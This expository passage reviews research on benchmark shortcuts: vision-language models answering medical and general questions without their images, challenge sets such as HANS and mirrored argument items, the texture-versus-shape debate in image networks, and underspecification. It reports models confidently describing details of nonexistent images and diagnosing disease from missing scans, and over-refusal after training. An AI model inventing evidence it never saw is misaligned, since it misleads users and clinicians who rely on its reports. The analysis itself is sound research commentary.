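Asadi and colleagues tested four models from 2025: Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). Each model took each benchmark twice, once normally and once without the images or video frames. The instructions stayed the same, so a model could be told to base its answer on an image that it had not received. They then calculated a mirage score:

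mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figures for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well random guessing would do. All 430 test questions in VQA-RAD are yes-or-no, so a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM offer five options, so chance is 20%. Asadi and colleagues published the number of correct answers without images for three of the models and three of the benchmarks, and the third and fourth columns below are calculated from those numbers. The last column gives accuracy with images after a cleaning procedure explained later.

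| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage score (%) | With images, cleaned benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 39.1 |
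| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 23.2 |

Asadi and colleagues write that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. That would mean every mirage score was above 50%, but by their own counts Gemini-3-Pro's was slightly below 50% on two benchmarks. All nine accuracy scores without images are still well above chance.

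Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, and the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Medical mirages tended to indicate disease. When the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing image, its common answers included conditions such as melanoma and heart attack. In that test, however, the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached.

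### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The four models had learned from public text that may have included some of the test questions. To test a model without that advantage, Asadi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It was released about nine months before ReXVQA, a benchmark of some 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and their answers, with the images removed.

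On the private held-out test, the model outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations of its answers were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. In *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, Tangermann quotes Asadi as saying that models can exploit patterns in a question or a whole dataset, along with how common each condition is, even when the question looks unsolvable to a person.

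Like the premise-blind classifiers, this model shows that the questions contain strong clues to their answers, but not that the other models on the leaderboard used them. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the text-only model could learn the benchmark's patterns from 100,000 answered questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably had no such training.

### Why accuracy fell when the model was told to guess

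Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, both with and without a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with that sentence on all three benchmarks they tried. Among the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the sentence in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

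They propose that a model warned about the missing image reasons cautiously from the question's text, while an unwarned model behaves as if it had an image and also uses patterns in the benchmark that people cannot easily spot. This fits their finding that naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. But they acknowledge that they inferred the explanation from the answers alone. The warning could have lowered accuracy for a simpler reason, such as shorter reasoning or more refusals.

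A test that tells a model to guess can miss questions that the model would have answered correctly without the image. MicroVQA had used a check of this kind to remove language shortcuts, and MMMU-Pro had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Only those who took the scores at face value overlooked the possibility that models could answer without the image. Both benchmarks included checks for it, but these were too weak to rule it out, at least for later models, just as the blinders used on Clever Hans were too small.

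### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning procedure called B-Clean. First, every model being compared answers the whole benchmark without images and without a warning that they are missing. The researchers then remove each question that at least one model got right, and test all the models on the remaining questions with images. They can optionally train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then discard any remaining questions it answers correctly. They did not use this optional step in the results given here.

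Cleaning the benchmarks, by removing every question that GPT-5.1 or either of the two Gemini models answered correctly without the image, left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, or about a quarter of each. Cleaning also removes sound questions that a model happened to guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, with no clues in the text, all three would be wrong on 0.8³, or 51%, of the questions, so cleaning would remove about half of a sound benchmark. Asadi and colleagues caution that a high removal rate does not necessarily mean poor quality, and that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

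The cleaned MMMU-Pro gives the best evidence in the study that the models use images. All three models had answered all 428 remaining questions wrongly without the image, and with it they got 67% to 73% right. A model that ignored the image could have done this only with a great deal of luck on the second attempt. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the models scored 15% to 23%, about what random guessing would give. Those questions may be very hard or have wrong official answers, or the models may have repeated the answers they gave without the image, which were all wrong.

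The cleaning also made GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swap places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. After cleaning, the gaps were only about five and ten questions respectively, too few to say which model was better.

### Does a model that can do without images ignore them?

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims for current AI, called the *Mirage* paper "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an online essay, instead blames benchmarks that can be answered correctly from text alone, and disputes the popular story that models bypass images completely. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images either. As in language inference, a model's score without the full input cannot show whether the model uses that input when it is available.

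Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training does not guarantee that a model uses its images. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training usually minimises a loss that is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If the best possible model that ignores images has loss L(text), and the best possible model that uses them has loss L(full), then

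L(text) − L(full) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H measures uncertainty about the answer, and I measures how much the image reduces that uncertainty once the question is known. Suppose the answer is yes or no and the image always settles it. If the question leaves both answers equally likely, ignoring the image adds one bit per question to the model's average loss. If the question makes one answer 90% likely, ignoring the image adds only 0.47 bits. Training therefore favours using the image only weakly when the questions give the answers away, though it still does so as long as the image adds information.

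Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data contain no examples with missing images, so the loss does not depend on how a model responds to them. A model could make good use of every image it receives and still invent one when none is provided. They tested ten openly available models, some of them with several training runs, on blank images and on images that belonged to other questions. Without training on such images, the models answered as if they had proper evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. After training that included them, with refusal as the right response, the rate fell to between 3% and 18%.

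On MMStar, a benchmark not used in this training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within one percentage point of its previous value. Models can therefore almost stop inventing images without much effect on their accuracy, so the inventing reveals little about how they get their ordinary answers. After the training, the models also sometimes refused to answer when they had the right image. This happened in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four training runs of the same model.

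### Blank and shuffled images

*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 Italian medical exam questions that explicitly required an image, replacing each image with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, while GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points. Felizzi and colleagues took the large drop as a sign that GPT-4o relied most on the images. But they also report that its accuracy fell largely because it refused to answer. The refusals show that GPT-4o detected the blank placeholders, which doesn't establish that it had relied more on the real images than the other models did.

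Testing a model with the wrong image, rather than no image, still gives it something to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model with real, blank and shuffled images, using 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One version had extra training on medical questions with images, by a method that rewards only correct answers. It scored 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the original, but shuffling the images changed 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the original. Training for accuracy may therefore have made the model less sensitive to images.

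Zafar and colleagues also say the other 60.2% of its answers ignored the image, which does not follow. One of their questions was "Is the liver normal?" If the substitute scan also shows a normal liver, a model that reads both scans correctly will answer yes twice. They also found that a version trained only on text scored 65% with shuffled pathology images and 56% with the right ones, but with 100 questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

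### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues solved the liver problem by controlling what the substitute image showed. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five vision-language models, two text-only models and an image-only classifier. For questions about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present, they kept the wording fixed and swapped the X-ray for one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the new X-ray had the same official label for that finding, so the right answer stayed the same. In an opposite-label swap, the right answer changed. They then counted how many of a model's correct answers about the original X-rays changed after the swap.

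| Model | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Correct answers changed by same-label swap (%) | Correct answers changed by opposite-label swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

The difference between the last two columns measures whether answers follow the label. It is 0 for a model whose answer never depends on the image and 100 for a perfect one. For Qwen3-VL-32B it is 48.4 − 25.7, or 22.7. Qwen, Gemma and MedGemma clearly used the X-ray, though they repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the right answer had changed. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not the label did. Repeating the test with 1,380 questions from another X-ray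 collection left every model in the same category as before.

The test showed that one model ignored the images and three others used them. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model used the images. MedGemma-27B-text, which saw no X-rays, scored 55.3% overall, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. On a block of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, beating Gemma, because it nearly always answered yes. On questions whose answers depended on the X-ray, Gemma beat it by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on yes and no cases.

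Lotfinia and colleagues also show why removing the image cannot replace a swap. When they substituted a photograph of a cat, the three models that used X-rays said no whenever they answered a question about a finding. Gemma mostly declined to answer, pointing out that there was "no chest". The remaining accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were no, so it did not show how the models used real X-rays.

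The two X-rays in a swap also differ in ways other than the finding, such as medical devices or the way the image was taken, and a model could rely on these instead. To check where the evidence was, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked for the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the three models' correct answers, while a box of the same size in a far corner changed 3% to 10%, so the models relied on the marked region to some extent. They may still have used the image for the answers that didn't change. Signs of disease often remain visible outside the box, and two radiologists who read some of the same altered X-rays changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers.

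The same radiologists scored 86% and 82% on 200 questions split evenly between yes and no answers, while no system scored above 73%. In another 80 questions, the finding was always present, so LLaVA-Med outscored every radiologist with a perfect score by answering yes each time. The text-only model used subtler clues to outscore radiologists on ReXVQA, but both results show that outscoring experts can mean little when the answers can be inferred from the questions.

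### Evidence from inside the models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages while the image was present. They trained probes on two openly available models. Probes are simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as input. To label each response, the researchers checked how the model answered without the image. The response counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if it said it could not answer. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they compared responses to different phrasings of the same question about the same image.

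On these pairs, the basic probes were right 57% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network. A classifier given only the words of the responses scored 45% to 67%. Probes that compared the model's internal state with and without the image reached 97%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the labels depended on what the model wrote without the image.

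Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally. They present this as a finding in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they call it a hypothesis and describe the evidence as correlational. The labels also leave the original question open, since a model may read the image properly and still give the answer it would have given without it.

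Another approach is to choose questions on which text alone cannot help. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses pairs of images that require opposite answers to the same question, much as Goyal and colleagues had done. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text gets one of each pair right, so it scores 50% without images. GPT-4o scored about 66 points higher with the real images, but most of its answers without them were not in the required format and counted as wrong, so the gain reflects both better answers and better formatting. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge whether a given answer about an image is correct. Blanking the image made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of model and test condition, so these models also got some of their information from the image.

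## Test items on which two explanations predict different answers

If a model succeeds without part of its input, the test must contain clues to the answers, but an ordinary model may not use them. A challenge set tests whether it does. Researchers state the rival explanation as a definite rule, look for items on which the rule and the accepted explanation predict different answers, and run the trained model on those items. Both explanations make a high score on the standard test likely, but a model that gives the rule's answers on the new items can't also be giving the intended ones. A well-built challenge set is therefore a severe test, a concept discussed in a later section.

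It is hard to build items that differ from ordinary ones only in the way that makes the two explanations predict different answers. If the items are also unusual in some other way, the model may fail for a reason unrelated to either explanation.

### Choosing the missing premise of an argument

"It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on an unstated assumption, called a warrant, that it is bad to get wet. Ivan Habernal and colleagues built a test around warrants, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The designers wrote the wrong warrant to make the same reason support the opposite claim.

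*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports first experiments with a language model, which did about as well as chance on the test items, and some small neural networks. It concludes that looking at which words or phrases occur is not enough to solve the task. In a competition the following year, only one system scored above 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then got 77% accuracy from BERT in the best of 20 training runs, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task and 90.9% for people with it. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn anything. Niven and Kao still found BERT's performance suspiciously good, because the items depend on facts about the world that the 1,210 training examples do not supply. But BERT may have learned such facts from its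 earlier training on Wikipedia, which includes a good deal about Google and monopolies, so this was only a suspicion.

They looked for words that gave the answer away, and measured each word in two ways. Its coverage is the share of items in which it appears in just one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. In the test items, however, its productivity was only 52%, with a coverage of 77%. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses when that doesn't settle the matter would therefore score

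0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50 = 0.515

on the test, hardly better than chance. So "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", and BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

BERT reached 71% in its best run when given only the two warrants, without the reason or the claim. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. But the gains appear only in the best runs. The median fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added. Like the premise-blind classifiers, these models can't show what BERT did with the complete item.

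The design of the task made a better experiment possible. Because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, negating the claim turns it into the right one. Here is one item, slightly reworded:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Rival search engines all send their users to Google |
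| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send their users to Google | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google |

In a test set that contains both versions of each item, each warrant is right once and wrong once. A model that uses only the warrants will pick the same one both times and score exactly 50%, while a model that follows the argument will change its choice and keep its score. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5% and a best score of 53.3%.

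Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." The collapse is very good evidence that BERT made almost no use of the claim, but weaker evidence about what it used instead. In the original Google item, the right warrant is also true, so a model that picked the more plausible warrant would also fall to 50% on the mirrored set. Reliance on cue words fits the results, but this set cannot distinguish it from any other rule that uses only the warrants.

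The task's designers had considered that words alone might give the answers, but dismissed the idea after testing weaker models. When they added mirrored items to their training data, their networks did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that the task needs more than words. In hindsight, the same result would also be expected from networks that could learn only from word cues.

### Three rules that ignore what a sentence means

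For language inference, the accepted explanation had survived the premise-blind classifiers in a weaker form, since good models clearly did use the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked how they used it. They suspected that models compare the two sentences superficially, by three rules:

| Rule: the premise entails... | An item on which the rule fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
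|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent: any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. The last column counts the MultiNLI training pairs that the rule gets right and wrong. Even the pairs that contradict a rule may do little to stop a model from learning it. Of the 261 that contradict the lexical overlap rule, 133 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could keep the rule and learn an exception for negation.

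The challenge set is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. To keep the items ordinary, they chose nouns that could plausibly do or undergo whatever the verb described, which excluded pairs such as a student reading a book and a book reading a student. Where an item depended on a verb taking a particular construction, they used only verbs that did so at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data.

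They trained four models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in order, and SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. The fourth was BERT. On the half of HANS where the rules give the right answer, entailment, all four scored between 93% and 100% for every rule. The other half, where the answer is "not entailed", went very differently:

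| Model | MultiNLI test (%) | Lexical overlap fails (%) | Subsequence fails (%) | Constituent fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would give about 50% in every column but the first. The models did far worse because they answered "entailment" almost every time. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Paid online workers averaged 76% but, unlike the models, were about equally accurate on both halves. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

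BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It probably had the grammar to tell them apart. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think the examples in MultiNLI did not make clear that this knowledge matters for inference. To test this, they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%, without reusing any test pair. BERT then scored close to 100% in every part of HANS. Its score on the standard test, MultiNLI, barely changed, rising from 84.1% to 84.4%, even though the model had stopped following the rules.

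Some of this improvement was narrow. On a separate set of overlapping sentence pairs about comparisons, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. When McCoy and colleagues kept non-entailed passives in the added data but left out entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut, treating a passive as a sign of non-entailment.

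HANS refutes the claim that these models had learned how sentence structure bears on inference, but it does not show that the three rules produced the 84% on MultiNLI. The lexical overlap rule, which includes the other two, applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. If the test pairs are similar, the strict rule would determine the answers to less than 1% of them. A looser version, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, could explain more of the score, as could the clues in the hypotheses.

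The rival explanation predated HANS. Lai and Hockenmaier had already reported their finding about SICK, and other researchers had tested word overlap in inference models in 2018. HANS made the explanation precise enough for researchers to predict which items a model would get wrong.

### A hundred copies of BERT

All of these figures for BERT on HANS came from single trained models. Training involves chance, because some of the model's adjustable numbers start at random values and the examples come in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI to see whether it would learn the same thing every time. All started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the starting values of the small classifier on top and in the order of the examples.

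| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap fails | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – premise with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence fails | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent fails | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI items. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all were wrong on 526. These results gave no reason to expect that some copies would reject two thirds of the swapped sentences while others accepted every one.

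A researcher who trained one BERT could therefore have reported nearly total reliance on word overlap or a modest grasp of grammar, depending on the random seed. The statement "BERT trained on MultiNLI learned the overlap rule" is strictly about one trained copy, rather than BERT or MultiNLI in general. But even the best copy scored only 55% on the overlap items as a whole, a little above chance, and none did well on passives.

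The copies may also fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues on these same 100 copies. In a landscape where each position is a setting of the model's adjustable numbers and the height is the model's error, the copies that did relatively well on the overlap items lie in one basin and the copies that failed lie in another. Training therefore seems to have reached different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

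### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers tested explanations of image recognition in a similar way. Convolutional networks became very good at ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and many researchers thought the networks did this by combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that "the network acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category." Evidence besides the ImageNet score also supported this view. Visualisations of the later layers often highlighted parts of objects, and in 2016 Kubilius and colleagues concluded from many experiments that networks learn something like human perception of shape.

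In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) contrast the shape hypothesis with a texture hypothesis, that surfaces such as fur matter more to the networks than the shape of the whole object. Leon Gatys and colleagues had already found in 2015 that a simple classifier using only a network's record of textures could do almost as well as the network itself. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge later built networks that could inspect only small patches of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard network that sees the whole picture. These results showed that texture could be enough for much of the score, but not that ordinary networks depended on it.

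Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from the pictures. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but they had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the pictures looked unfamiliar. The decisive experiment therefore kept both shape and texture but matched the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. They chose only pictures that all four networks in the study recognised correctly, so that failure to recognise the originals could not explain a network's answer to a combination. This gave 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. For a cat with the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

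Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it much less often:

- AlexNet, 42.9%
- GoogLeNet, 31.2%
- ResNet-50, 22.1%
- VGG-16, 17.2%

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial share of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

To find out whether the preference for texture was built into the networks, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, which they attribute to its use of shape. Later work by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that the repainting may have improved robustness regardless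 of its effect on the preference for shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

The texture account also became widely accepted and was then challenged. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to how the conflicting pictures were made and how people were tested on them. The borrowed texture brought colours and bits of outline with it, so a network that seemed to follow texture may have followed those. The texture also covered the background, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

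They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy was lost. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and using a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape, meaning the outlines of parts. A smoothing filter that spares strong edges weakens texture, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

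| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture and nearly three quarters when the shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape.

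Both experiments can be right about what they measured, because a conflict shows which cue determines the answer when two disagree, while suppression shows which cue the model needs. Suppose a network adds up evidence and needs 2.5 points to recognise an object. In an ordinary photograph, shape contributes 3 points and texture 2. The network still succeeds without the texture but fails without the shape, so suppression shows that it relies on shape. Now suppose a conflicting texture covers the whole picture, including the background, and this doubles the texture's contribution to 4. Texture now outweighs shape by 4 points to 3, so the conflict experiment shows a texture bias in the same network.

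The dispute is also partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle in it has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture local shape. The conflicting pictures could not show whether a network relied on texture or local shape, because both pointed to the same category.

The shuffling result is evidence against the explanation that the network uses only texture. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so each piece in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels across and keeps its texture. Moving the pieces should hardly affect a network that merely tallied textures. The seams between the pieces might affect it, however, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments can introduce such artefacts.

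Their ranking of local shape above texture is less certain, because the treatments differ in strength. They measured that smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape. The two scales are not directly comparable, but smoothing seems to have been the weaker treatment. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%, so that network depended on texture far more than people do, as Geirhos and colleagues had said, even if it also depended on local shape.

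Neither experiment restores the strong form of the original shape hypothesis. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the global shape was broken up. People kept 96.5% of theirs, which suggests that these photographs are recognisable without global shape.

### Underspecification

The procedure that trained the hundred BERTs is underspecified, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for a training procedure that can return many models with equally good held-out scores. When those models behave differently elsewhere, the scores alone can't be used to pick the one people want.

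Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass the disease on and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. If I is the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch the disease and N the population, then

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. Both fit the early figures equally well, so more careful fitting would not help to choose between them. But in the standard solution of the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

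Large neural networks have millions of unknowns rather than two. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only details that should not matter, mostly the random seed. They confirmed that the held-out scores stayed nearly equal, then applied stress tests, which each measure a particular behaviour that the held-out score does not.

| Models | What varied | What stayed nearly equal | What diverged |
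|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 networks | Seed | ImageNet accuracy: 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Accuracy on pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image networks (BiT) | Seed and starting values in the last stage of training | ImageNet accuracy: 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Accuracy with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
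| 100 BERTs judging how similar two sentences are | Seeds in both stages of training | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with real employment: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERTs working out whom a pronoun refers to | Seeds in both stages of training | Accuracy: 96.0% to 96.5% | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The last column for the BERT models comes from sentences about professions. A model with a strong gender association treats "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely these associations followed the share of women in each profession in the United States. Some models' associations followed it much more closely than those of other models with practically the same score.

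A network's ordinary ImageNet score did not reliably predict its performance on the altered photographs, so picking the highest scorer would not have solved the problem. The results were less clear for ten models that diagnose skin conditions. Accuracy differed from model to model within groups of patients defined by skin type, but in only one of the four groups was the difference hard to attribute to small samples. One such result among four groups is not very surprising.

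D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut improves the held-out score. In the horse photographs, for instance, a source tag predicts a horse, so a network that ignores it loses useful information. Every copy should then tend to learn the shortcut, whereas underspecification makes copies differ. HANS seems to include both kinds of case. All 100 BERTs failed on passives, which suggests that MultiNLI lacks suitable examples or that the copies share a bias. Their results on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%, so a model could fit the training data whether or not it learned the distinction. Training more copies with different seeds might help with the swapped sentences, since a researcher could pick a good copy, but it would not help with the passives.

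### Newer models, and rivals nobody has stated

Newer image models do better under suppression. The CLIP model in the table above, which was trained on pictures paired with text, came within three and a half points of people on every treatment. Modern training alone raised ResNet-50's remaining accuracy under local shuffling from 27.6% to 61.8%. Burgert and colleagues warn that some of this gain may come from training techniques that resemble the treatments, such as blanking out parts of a picture.

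The results on HANS and the mirrored arguments come from 2019 models and shouldn't be generalized to today's much larger language models. A high score from a newer model would also need careful interpretation, because both sets have been public for years and the model may have trained on the items or similar ones. Such training can raise scores a lot, as BERT's near-perfect score after training on 30,000 similar examples shows.

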